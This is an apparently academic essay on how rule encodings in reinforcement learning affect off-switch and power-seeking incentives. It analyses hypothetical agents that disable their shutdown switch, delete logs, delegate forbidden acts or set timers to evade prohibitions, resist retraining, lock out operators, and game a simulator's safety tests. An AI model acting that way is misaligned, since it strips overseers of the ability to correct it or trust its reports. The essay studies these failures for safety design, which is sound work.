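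*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) traps the agent in any unsafe state it enters and penalizes it by $C$ at every later step. This is the closest published setup to a penalty on a permanent flag, and the paper proves that a large enough $C$ makes optimal policies take only safe actions. *ROSARL* (2023) finds that the smallest penalty that works depends on the size of the environment. In its chain-walk example, an agent with too small a penalty enters the unsafe state to avoid repeating steps in another state.

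### The second violation

A flag that stays on does not deter further violations. Suppose that settling in $b_3$ or $b_4$ requires the agent to delete its logs, which the designer also forbids. An agent in room B has already turned the flag on, so it will lose $w$ per step whatever it does next. Deleting the logs adds no further penalty, and the agent deletes them for half of all reward functions, just as it would if deletion were allowed.

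A counter partly fixes this. If the memory records the number of violations and the agent loses $w$ per step for each one, the penalty for $b_3$ rises to $2w$ per step, while the penalty for $b_1$ stays at $w$. With $w$ above 1, the agent never deletes its logs, even after disabling the switch. But a finite memory can't count without limit, as Toro Icarte and colleagues observed of reward machines, so the counter needs a cap. A counter that stops at $K$ has $K+1$ memory states and deters the first $K$ violations, but violation $K+1$ again adds no penalty. The cap does no harm if the environment offers at most $K$ chances to break the rules.

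A one-time penalty $p$ for each violation requires no memory. Under average reward, it deters only violations that keep recurring. An agent that breaks the rule every tenth step lowers its average reward by $p/10$, but an agent that breaks it a thousand times and then stops does not lower its average.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, gives two reasons not to use the seemingly simpler method of cancelling the agent's reward when it breaks a rule. Multiplying the reward by zero helps the agent if the reward was negative, and multiplying by zero twice is no worse for the agent than doing it once.

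Sometimes a violation should create a new duty, not just a larger penalty. Philosophers call such duties contrary-to-duty obligations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) says its method may fail to capture them, and suggests grading penalties by how much of the norm system the agent violates. A flag in the state makes these duties easy to encode. If an agent that disabled its switch ought to report doing so, and $b_1$ is the reporting state, the designer can make the penalty in $(b_1,1)$ smaller than in $(b_2,1)$.

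### Strict priority

Alcaraz objects to penalties as well, because if rewards have no upper bound, a large enough reward will always outweigh the penalty for a violation. The agent in the thesis therefore keeps separate estimates of each action's future violations and future reward. It considers only the actions that minimise expected violations, and uses reward to choose among them.

In the off-switch example, this leaves "stop" and "comply", as if the designer had removed "disable". The two encodings differ when every available action breaks a rule. A shield then blocks every action, whereas an agent with strict priorities picks the action with the smallest violation.

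Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive priorities like these from axioms about preferences. Their "Safety First" axiom holds that any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than any safe prospect. This violates continuity, the axiom that some mixture of the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. Representing the preferences therefore requires two numbers, the probability of safety, which is compared first, and expected reward, which breaks ties. They prove that with discounting, a finite environment still has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, and that the optimal policies are exactly those that pick a best action in each state.

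This is enough to make the power-seeking theorems apply again. If we remove the actions in each augmented state that aren't best for compliance, we get an ordinary MDP in which the agent maximises reward. The theorems apply to that MDP, whatever they implied about the original one.

In a fixed finite environment, a large enough penalty has the same effect as strict priority. Let $\delta$ be the smallest nonzero difference in discounted violations between two deterministic policies with the same starting state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total discounted rewards differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so any penalty above $1/(\delta(1-\gamma))$ per violation puts compliance first. If $\delta$ is one in a million and $\gamma=0.99$, this threshold is 100 million. Strict priority doesn't require the designer to know $\delta$.

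The designer can still get details wrong. An agent that discounts violations will put them off rather than avoid them. At $\gamma=0.9$, a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps counts as 0.35 of a violation now, so the agent prefers it to a 40% chance of an immediate one. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations when episodes are finite. Averaging violations over time doesn't help either, because a single violation has a long-run rate of zero. The designer has to count either total violations or the time the flag is on. In the version that Shakerinava and colleagues derive for sequences of events, an unsafe event makes everything after it irrelevant, so an agent that had disabled its switch would be indifferent between reporting what it did, carrying on and deleting its logs.

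### Limiting the risk

The last encoding accepts some violations. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected totals of others above fixed limits:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(r_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi(r_i)\geq\theta_i\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,n$$

Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that the visit distributions of all policies, including randomized ones, form a solid with flat faces, and that each limit cuts off part of it.

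Suppose the agent in the off-switch example may disable the switch with probability at most 1/4. Write $x_o$ for the probability that it ends in outcome $o$. The seven probabilities are nonnegative, add up to 1, and satisfy

$$x_{b_1}+x_{b_2}+x_{b_3}+x_{b_4}\leq\tfrac14$$

At least one optimal policy always lies at a corner of this set, meaning a point that isn't a mixture of other permitted points. Three corners each give a single outcome with certainty (shutdown, $a_1$ or $a_2$). The other 12 each give one of those outcomes with probability 3/4 and one of the four outcomes in room B with probability 1/4.

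When the best of the seven outcomes keeps the rule, the agent simply picks it. When the best is in room B, which happens for 4/7 of reward functions, the agent uses its whole allowance. It disables the switch with probability 1/4 and otherwise goes to the best outcome that keeps the rule. The overall probability of a violation is therefore

$$\frac47\cdot\frac14=\frac17$$

The agent ends in shutdown with probability 2/7 and in room A with probability 4/7.

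Turner and colleagues' theorems do not cover these new mixed options. The theorems compare what deterministic policies can do, and no deterministic policy disables the switch a quarter of the time. Relabelling states also cannot turn a certain outcome into a mixture. Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem still applies because it requires only the agent's choice probabilities. If shutdown is the more likely ending, swapping its reward with the reward of $a_1$ or $a_2$ redirects the agent. Swapping with $b_1$ may not, since the agent can go there only a quarter of the time. Two swaps guarantee a majority of two to one for avoiding shutdown, compared with six to one when there is no limit. When all seven rewards differ, shutdown is the more likely ending for exactly 1/3 of the orbit.

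| Encoding, under average reward | Long-run options | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7 outcomes | 4/7 |
| "Disable" removed | 3 outcomes | 0 |
| One-time penalty of any size | 7 outcomes | 4/7 |
| Penalty of 1/2 per step on the flag | 7 outcomes | about 0.05 |
| Penalty above 1 per step on the flag | 7 outcomes | 0 |
| Strict priority, counting time with the flag on | 7 outcomes, 3 of them acceptable | 0 |
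| Risk limit of 1/4 | mixtures with 15 corners | 1/7 |

No penalty can reproduce the effect of the risk limit. Suppose $b_1$ is worth 1, $a_1$ is worth 0.6 and everything else is worth 0. Under average reward, a penalty on the flag below 0.4 per step makes the agent always disable, and one above 0.4 makes it never disable. At exactly 0.4 the agent is indifferent, so disabling every time is as optimal as disabling with probability 1/4. Massiani and colleagues and Szepesvári's post both give examples of this failure.

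The deeper reason is that a risk limit violates independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse the preference between them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a four-history example that is easy to reproduce here. An agent under the limit must prefer certain shutdown to certain $b_1$, which the limit forbids. If each is mixed with a 3/4 chance of $a_1$, both mixtures are allowed, and the agent prefers the one that contains $b_1$ if $b_1$ has a higher reward than shutdown. Strict priority violates only continuity, not independence, which is why it still has deterministic optimal policies.

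The behavior a risk limit permits also depends on the agent's possible starting states. If a coin toss decides whether the agent faces the off-switch example or a harmless task, an overall limit of 1/4 lets it disable the switch half the times it faces the off-switch example.

For the same reason, Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can perfectly enforce a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1. In their example, the limit is 1/2, and chance sends the agent to one of two states, each with a safe action and an action that leads to disaster. An agent is within the limit if it would take the dangerous action in only one of the states, but not if it would take it in both. When the agent is in one state, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other, so it must either block some agents that are within the limit or let through some that are not.

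### Absolute constraints and small risks

Philosophers have argued about rules of this kind for much longer under the name absolutism, which holds that some duties outweigh any amount of good. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training such duties into AI systems and gives the off switch as one application. Earlier proposals tried to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch, but that indifference is very hard to achieve. Barrington's agent may prefer that nobody presses it, but has a duty not to interfere and a duty to comply if someone does.

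The standard objection to absolute constraints is that they forbid nearly everything, since almost any act carries some risk of violating a duty. Driving to the supermarket, for example, might kill someone. Barrington cites a dozen works that raise this kind of problem, and Heck and colleagues make the same objection to classical shields in engineering terms.

Suppose that in the off-switch example a fault disables the switch in 1% of the cases where the agent complies, and that stopping carries no such risk. An agent with strict priorities then always stops, whatever its rewards. More generally, some action always has the lowest risk, so the agent can still choose, but tiny differences in risk determine every choice and rewards stop mattering. Such an agent is not retargetable, so the theorems predict no tendency to avoid shutdown, but the agent is also useless for other tasks.

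Barrington replies that the agent should round each act's expected deontic weight to the nearest multiple of some number $n$, which depends on the context. Deontic weight measures how far an act upholds or violates the agent's duties, with violations counting as negative. The agent picks the acts with the best rounded weight and breaks ties by expected value. If disabling the switch has weight −1 and $n=0.1$, complying has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to zero. The agent can then choose between stopping and complying by expected value, while disabling the switch on purpose is still ruled out.

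Rounding the expectation works better than the more common proposal of ignoring small probabilities. A one-in-a-million risk of killing one person rounds to zero, but the same risk of killing a billion people has an expected weight of −1,000 and does not. Rounding also helps when every option is risky. If two acts carry serious and almost identical risks of killing someone, their weights almost always round to the same number, so a large benefit can decide between them.

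But rounding again allows some risk. If deliberately randomising counts as an act, an agent that disables the switch with probability 0.04 has an expected weight of −0.04, which also rounds to zero. With $n=0.1$, the constraint then behaves much like a risk limit of 5%, and an agent that wants to be in room B will use that allowance. To prevent this, Barrington would need to treat chosen risks differently from accidental ones, which the rounding rule alone does not do.

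Small risks also add up. An agent that takes a 1% risk a hundred times violates its duty at least once with probability 63%, even though the risk of each act rounds to zero. To address this, Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. The agent must then remember how much risk it has taken, so even a constraint on single acts requires an augmented state.

Heck and colleagues work out what such a record would contain. Their optimistic shield adds up how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones available, weighting each by the probability of getting that far. Once a choice would push the total over the allowance, the shield permits only the safest actions. In one example, the safest policy has a 10% risk and the limit is 20%. The agent's first choice adds 4.5 percentage points, so the optimistic shield allows it. A pessimistic shield,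 which assumes the worst about everything it can't observe, blocks the same choice. Only the pessimistic shield guarantees that every agent stays within the limit. Both shields need the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions, which a memory automaton that reads only events can't record.

Barrington's agents do not maximise expected value, and a case called Ronnie's Revolver shows why. Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, pulling the trigger kills her but saves many other people. If an empty chamber comes up, pulling only frightens her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He should not pull if he knows the chamber is loaded, or if he knows it is empty. If he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero and he has a chance to save many lives, so he should pull. This violates the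 sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence.

Critics might call that irrational, or expect a capable system to unlearn it, since agents that violate such axioms can end up with worse outcomes than they could have had. Barrington answers that an absolutist never judged acts by outcomes alone, and that training can reward right acts directly rather than good outcomes. A system that prescribes a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient would be penalised even when the patient recovers, because the reward depends on the risk it took. This reply seems right if the trainers can measure the risk, since training that penalises maximising expected value would not push a system towards it.

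Barrington also sketches a design with two modules, in which one maximises reward and the other vetoes any proposal with an unacceptable risk. This design is effectively a shield, and the reward-maximising module learns to propose only what the other will approve. Barrington concedes that such a system will be motivated to look for loopholes in its duties, so the duties need precise wording. The "delegate" option is such a loophole in the full off-switch example.

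## Whether prohibitions reduce power incentives or move them

An agent that is forbidden to disable its own off-switch can still get someone else to disable it. Such a rule *reduces* the incentive to gain power if the high-power outcomes that made the forbidden act attractive become optimal for fewer reward functions. It *relocates* the incentive if those outcomes stay optimal for as many reward functions as before and the agent reaches them by permitted acts. In the off-switch example, the high-power outcomes are the four terminal states in room B.

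The calculations start with hard prohibitions, which remove actions, and with base rewards that don't depend on the flag. Penalties and risk limits leave the forbidden outcomes reachable, so they need separate analysis. Results without a named source follow from the definitions. Unless stated otherwise, the agent maximises average reward, and each terminal state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$.

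### What the agent can still reach

Removing "disable" moves the agent's whole incentive to delegating without reducing it, because the agent can still reach all seven terminal states. Room B contains the best one with probability 4/7, just as it did without the rule, and the agent now always gets there by delegating. POWER at the start doesn't change either, and still approaches 7/8, the expected largest of seven draws, as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

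Corollary 6.14, the shutdown result of Turner and colleagues, covers only where average-optimal agents tend to end up. It therefore gives no reason to expect that a rule about how they get there will change that outcome.

If the designer removes "delegate" as well, only shutdown, $a_1$ and $a_2$ remain. Room B's probability falls to 0, the probability that the best outcome avoids shutdown falls from 6/7 to 2/3, and POWER at the start falls from 7/8 to 3/4. This is a real reduction, but most of the reward functions whose best outcome was in room B now have their best permitted outcome in room A. These functions made up 4/7 of the total, and they split equally among the three remaining outcomes, so 8/21 of all reward functions move from room B to room A and 4/21 move to shutdown.

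| What the designer forbids | Outcomes left | Room B best | Shutdown avoided | POWER at the start, as $\gamma\to1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 4/7 | 6/7 | 7/8 |
| "Disable" | 7 | 4/7 | 6/7 | 7/8 |
| "Disable" and "delegate" | 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| "Comply" | 5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 5/6 |
| Everything except "stop" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The pattern holds in any deterministic environment where each policy settles in a single outcome. Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of outcomes the agent could reach without the prohibition, and $\mathcal X_{\text{ok}}$ the set it can reach without ever breaking it. Under a hard prohibition, the agent can settle only in augmented states $(x,0)$ with $x$ in $\mathcal X_{\text{ok}}$. Since the reward ignores the flag, the best average reward it can get is

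$$\max_{x\in\mathcal X_{\text{ok}}}R(x)$$

This expression includes only outcomes that the agent can reach without a violation. It does not include the route to $x$ or the forbidden acts. Two prohibitions that leave the same outcomes within reach therefore have the same effect on where the agent ends up, even if they forbid completely different acts.

When all rewards differ, each permitted outcome is the best one for an equal share of the orbit. For a set $H$ of high-power outcomes, the prohibition therefore changes the share of the orbit that favours $H$ from

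$$\frac{|H|}{|\mathcal X|}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{|H\cap\mathcal X_{\text{ok}}|}{|\mathcal X_{\text{ok}}|}$$

A prohibition reduces the incentive to seek power only if it removes a larger fraction of the high-power outcomes than of all outcomes. Otherwise, it can strengthen the incentive. For example, forbidding "comply" removes two low-power outcomes and raises room B's share from 4/7 to 4/5, although the agent's POWER at the start falls.

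In an environment with chance events, the agent chooses among probability distributions over outcomes. The same rule applies to the distributions it can get without risking a violation, but counting them no longer gives the shares.

In larger environments, shutdown avoidance is very hard to reduce by prohibiting outcomes. Suppose there are 1,001 outcomes, one of which is shutdown. The best outcome avoids shutdown for 1,000/1,001 of the orbit, or 99.9%. A prohibition that removes 900 of the other outcomes leaves 101, and the share falls only to 100/101, or 99.0%. With $n$ permitted alternatives to shutdown, the share is $n/(n+1)$, so the designer would have to remove 999 of the 1,000 to bring it down to half. The prohibition still works if the designer was worried about the 900 outcomes themselves, since the chance that one of them is best falls from about 90% to zero, but it does almost nothing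 to address the danger that the agent resists being switched off.

Discounting can turn relocation into partial reduction, because a detour takes time. Suppose that only terminal states give rewards, that stopping takes as long as settling in room A, and that getting to room B by delegation takes ten steps longer. Room B's best reward then counts for $\gamma^{10}$ of its value relative to the others, and room B is optimal with probability

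$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\gamma^{10}M\right)^3\right]=\frac47\,\gamma^{30}$$

where $M$ is the largest of the four draws in room B. The cube is the chance that all three other draws are smaller. At $\gamma=0.99$ the probability is about 0.42, and at $\gamma=0.9$ about 0.02. Making the permitted route slower deters impatient agents, but it has no effect on an agent that maximises average reward.

### "I must not do this" and "this must not happen"

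Forbidding "delegate" closes the loophole in the off-switch example because only the agent can set events in motion there. The designer might think of the stronger rule as "the switch must not end up disabled", which differs from "I must not disable the switch" once other people can act on their own.

Moral philosophers call "I must not do this" an agent-relative rule because it gives each agent a different aim, that of not doing it themselves. "This must not happen" is agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same aim. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick contrasted treating rights as limits on what one may do with treating violations of rights as something to minimise. An agent that minimises violations may have to violate one person's rights to prevent several violations by others.

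An agent-neutral rule can reward controlling other people. Suppose a technician would disable the switch with probability 0.2, and the agent's objective counts this as a loss of 10, on a scale where the outcomes themselves are worth between 0 and 1. The expected loss is $0.2\times10=2$, so locking the technician out is worth up to 2 to the agent, more than the difference between its best and worst outcomes. Every reward function on that scale favours locking the technician out, including those that would otherwise favour shutdown. Imperfect control that cuts the probability to 0.05 is still worth 1.5.

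The incentive grows with the number of people. If 50 people each have a 20% chance of committing a separate violation, controlling all of them is worth up to 100. The incentive is stronger still if preventing violations takes strict priority over reward, because the agent would then give up any amount of reward to lower the technician's chance of a violation from 20% to 19%.

Under an agent-relative rule, the agent is not penalized for what the technician does, so the rule gives it no reason to take control. Barrington's proposed absolute duties mostly have this form. The agent must not interfere with the shutdown button, but it has no duty to stop others from doing so. The drawback is the "delegate" loophole. In a grimmer example from Barrington, an AI that may not kill people makes their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

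A designer could choose a rule between these two, forbidding the agent to cause a violation either directly or through someone else. In the off-switch example, this removes both "disable" and "delegate" without making the agent responsible for a technician who acts alone. The memory automaton still needs only one bit, but the labelling function now has to identify when one of the agent's steps causes someone else to act. Asking or paying the technician clearly counts. It is less clear whether the agent breaks the rule by mentioning that the switch is unguarded, or by keeping quiet when the technician offers to help. By the reachable-outcome rule, room B stays within reach if even one way of prompting the technician is left unlabelled.

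### Controlling one's later self

A rule about the agent's own acts can create the same incentive across time. Suppose the agent expects its operators to retrain it, and after retraining it would disable a switch with probability 0.2. If its objective subtracts 10 for each of its own violations, present or future, then making that later act impossible is worth up to 2. The calculation is the same as for the technician, because penalizing future violations gives the agent a reason to control its later self, just as it would control another agent.

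The effect on power depends on how the agent makes the act impossible. It might destroy its own access to the switch. In the off-switch example, this means giving up both routes to room B, which lowers the agent's POWER from 7/8 to 3/4 and takes nothing from its operators. This resembles Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, which Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses to illustrate how an agent could bind its later self to a plan. The agent might instead prevent the retraining, which is also worth up to 2 but takes away the operators' ability to correct the agent. A penalty meant to protect the off switch can therefore give the agent a reason to resist modification.

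The agent may even break the rule now to avoid breaking it more often later. Suppose disabling the switch today is one violation but would prevent two certain violations after retraining. An agent that minimizes its total violations will disable the switch. Philosophers distinguish rules that are relative only to the agent from rules that are also relative to the time. Under a time-relative rule, the agent must not commit a violation now, even if it will commit more violations later as a result.

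Discounting gives a way to move between the two. Suppose the agent can commit at most one violation per step and discounts violations at a rate $\beta$, separately from its rewards. All the violations it could prevent from the next step onwards then count for at most

$$\beta+\beta^2+\beta^3+\cdots=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

of a violation now. When $\beta$ is below 1/2, this is less than 1, so the agent never commits a certain violation today to prevent later ones. At $\beta=0.99$, preventing a violation on each of the next two steps counts for 1.97, and the agent breaks the rule. Only at $\beta=0$ does it lose all reason to bind its later self, and that has a cost too. An agent that counts only the present step will walk into a corridor where every way forward is a violation.

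A hard prohibition avoids these incentives when the reward ignores the flag, because the agent gains nothing by preventing violations, its own or anyone else's. But the agent can still act before the prohibition starts. If the designer blocks "disable" from tomorrow onwards, the agent can set a timer today that will disable the switch tomorrow. This is another form of delegation, which the designer has to forbid separately.

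Gallow gives some reason to expect an agent to try to control its later self, finding that randomly drawn desires favour keeping those desires in many simple decisions. In one example, a superintelligent agent called Sia can either keep its desires and later choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose $a$. Sia may also care about whether its desires change, so there are three possible futures, two of which involve keeping them. If the values of these futures are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that the best of the three involves Sia keeping its desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues against the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If correct, this argument would weaken the case for expecting self-binding from any rational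 agent. It matters less for an agent trained to minimise violations over a whole task, because that training favours binding one's later self whether or not rationality requires it.

### Having options and having power over people

POWER measures how well the agent can do across a range of goals, and its definition does not include people. Room B has POWER 4/5 whether its four terminal states are jobs the operators would approve or ways of locking the operators out.

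Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they write that nobody yet formally understands when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. They point to separate work on games between an agent and a person, which measures the person's influence using an information-theoretic quantity called empowerment. In these games, an agent that minimises the person's empowerment becomes an adversary, while one that maximises it is helpful.

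Thorstad makes this gap a central objection. The argument for existential risk depends on a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would pursue some value so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems instead show that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. An agent can put itself in a better position to achieve its goals while wanting to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. It also matters how far an agent would go to achieve a goal. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

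Gallow reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which an agent's desires are random and may concern its own choices. Such an agent leans towards choices that leave it more choices later. But a future without people might contain fewer choices, since other deliberating agents keep forcing new decisions on us. People may threaten some of the agent's aims and help with others. One agent's power also doesn't have to come at another's expense.

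Keeping options open is not even the same as staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose there are at most ten rounds and the agent is equally likely to adopt any of the 11 possible plans, from stopping at once to playing every round. Ten of the plans begin with a round of roulette, so the agent plays with probability 10/11. Averaged over the plans, it survives with probability

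$$\frac1{11}\sum_{k=0}^{10}\left(\frac56\right)^k\approx0.47$$

although it could have survived for certain.

How strong the objection is depends on whether disempowering people is one outcome among many or a step towards many outcomes. Suppose ten of the 1,001 outcomes in the earlier environment involve disempowering people, and the agent can reach the other 991 without doing so. A disempowering outcome is then best for only about 1% of the orbit, even though avoiding shutdown is best for 99.9% of it. In this case, Thorstad and Gallow are right that the tendency to avoid shutdown shows little about disempowerment. But if the operators will shut the agent down unless it first takes away their ability to do so, every outcome except shutdown requires that step, and taking it is best for 99.9% of the orbit.

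The off-switch example is closer to the second case, since the four outcomes in room B all require someone to disable the switch. But it was built that way, and the theorems do not show that the real world resembles it, so a defender has to supply that premise. The example also does not show how much an agent will sacrifice for better options. Rewards that ignore the flag give no weight to what happens to the operators, which is the lack of concern that Thorstad says nobody has established. In the version of the example without delegation, even a moderate penalty for violations, 1/2 per step, was enough to cut room B's share from 4/7 to about 5%.

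*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives an example in which one person's power does not reduce anyone else's. A group of friends is ordering pizza, and all are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, and calls for a formal account of when seeking power means disempowering others.

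Suppose that a person in the off-switch example also cares about the seven outcomes, but the agent alone decides which one happens. The person's expected reward is 1/2 if their rewards are independent of the agent's, and 7/8 if the two have the same rewards. The agent's POWER is 7/8 in both cases, so the difference comes from how the person's goals compare with the agent's. Even when their rewards are the same, the person loses something that the expected reward does not measure, because the agent would keep choosing the old favourite if the person's goals changed.

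Because POWER differs from power over people, a prohibition that lowers the agent's POWER may increase the danger. Suppose $b_4$ is the only terminal state that harms people. With no prohibition, it is best with probability 1/7. If the designer forbids settling in $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, POWER at the start falls from 7/8 to 4/5, but $b_4$ is now best of the four remaining outcomes with probability 1/4. Forbidding only $b_4$ removes the harm but lowers POWER only to 6/7, so a designer who judged the two rules by how much they lower POWER would choose the wrong one.

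### What a prohibition would have to cover

Removing outcomes until the agent no longer tends to avoid shutdown would leave it with almost nothing to do. By the $n/(n+1)$ rule, the tendency disappears only when at most one alternative to shutdown is permitted. The table's last row shows the extreme case, in which the agent can only shut down.

This holds beyond the example because POWER is the average value of the best available policy over many goals. If users' tasks are drawn from the same distribution, and the agent carries out whatever task it receives, then its usefulness is that same average. Any prohibition that lowers the agent's POWER therefore makes it less useful by the same amount. Removing 900 of the 1,000 alternatives to shutdown lowers the average best reward only from about 0.999 to 0.990. The remaining 100 usually include a good option for any given goal, so the agent stays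 useful and also continues to avoid shutdown. A designer can avoid this tradeoff by forbidding outcomes that users should not request, but must first know which outcomes those are.

A narrower rule could require the agent to stop only when its operators ask it to. The state then has to record whether they have asked. Suppose the designer removes every action except "stop" after a request, and otherwise lets the agent stop or comply. The agent then obeys every request and can do the work in room A the rest of the time. This seems to be what most people want from an off switch.

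But the incentive has moved to an earlier point, before any shutdown request. If no request comes, the agent can expect the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. If one comes, it gets the reward for shutdown, which averages 1/2. For two thirds of reward functions, the agent strictly prefers that the request never comes. If the operators would make a request with probability 0.2, preventing it raises the agent's expected reward by 0.05 on average. Barrington's duty not to interfere with the button is meant to cover such prevention.

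That duty is hard to define because an agent can make a request less likely either by doing good work or by hiding bad work. A rule against lowering the chance of a request by any means would forbid the good work too. A rule against deception targets the right conduct, but it needs a labelling function that can recognise deception.

One could instead prohibit acts that designers would almost never want. Barrington argues that an AI that wants to kill millions of innocent people is much more likely to be misaligned than to have found a case where its makers would approve. Suppose the prior chance that they would want an act is one in a million, and the chance that the agent is misaligned about that act is one in a hundred. An agent that wants to perform it is then misaligned with probability of about 99.99%. Prohibiting such acts would rarely prevent the agent from doing the right thing. The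 argument works well for disabling an off switch, but less well for acquiring computing power or money, which legitimate tasks often require. Acquiring these resources is also the usual way an agent might gain power through permitted acts.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) doubt that any list of prohibited outcomes could be complete. They imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer can rule out any one failure after noticing it, but there are too many possible failures to list in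 advance.

Their Theorem 1 puts a lower limit on how much a designer would have to specify. Let $V^\dagger$ be the lowest acceptable level of performance, and let $q$ be slightly more than what a highly capable agent achieves when its objective is unrelated to the designer's. (It is the mean plus half a standard deviation.) Let $p$ be the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome in an environment it does not know in advance. If the designer's rewards for different outcomes are independent, identically distributed and unrelated to what the agent can bring about, the objective must carry at least

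$$\frac1p\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right]$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $q=0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, this comes to about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive amount by supposing that identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, which would require safe outcomes to be extraordinarily rare. So the theorem gives a reason to doubt short lists of forbidden outcomes, but the size of the problem depends on an assumption that is difficult to check.

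The theorem applies to objectives that judge only outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast these with objectives that judge the agent's actions directly, as in training an AI to imitate people. A rule against the agent's own acts is of the second kind, so it has to describe every forbidden way of acting rather than every bad outcome. A designer can easily miss one, as "delegate" and the timer show. Judging actions directly also gives up part of the appeal of capable agents, since an outcome-based objective can reward curing cancer even if no one knows how to do it.

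Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can still be useful. In their model, the agent maximises its imperfect objective minus a penalty for departing from a harmless starting policy, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets how hard it optimises. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer supplies, some combination of objective and $\lambda$ lets the agent do better than it could with no information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it.

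Limiting optimisation, however, does not remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent in the off-switch example starts with all seven outcomes equally likely and shifts towards the ones it values more. Averaged over a full orbit, each outcome has the same probability, so the agent avoids shutdown with probability 6/7 at every value of $\lambda$. The designer can change that figure only by changing the agent's starting probabilities. If the agent starts from a harmless policy of stopping whenever the operators ask, a small $\lambda$ keeps it close to that policy, and a larger one gives it more freedom to pursue the outcome it prefers.
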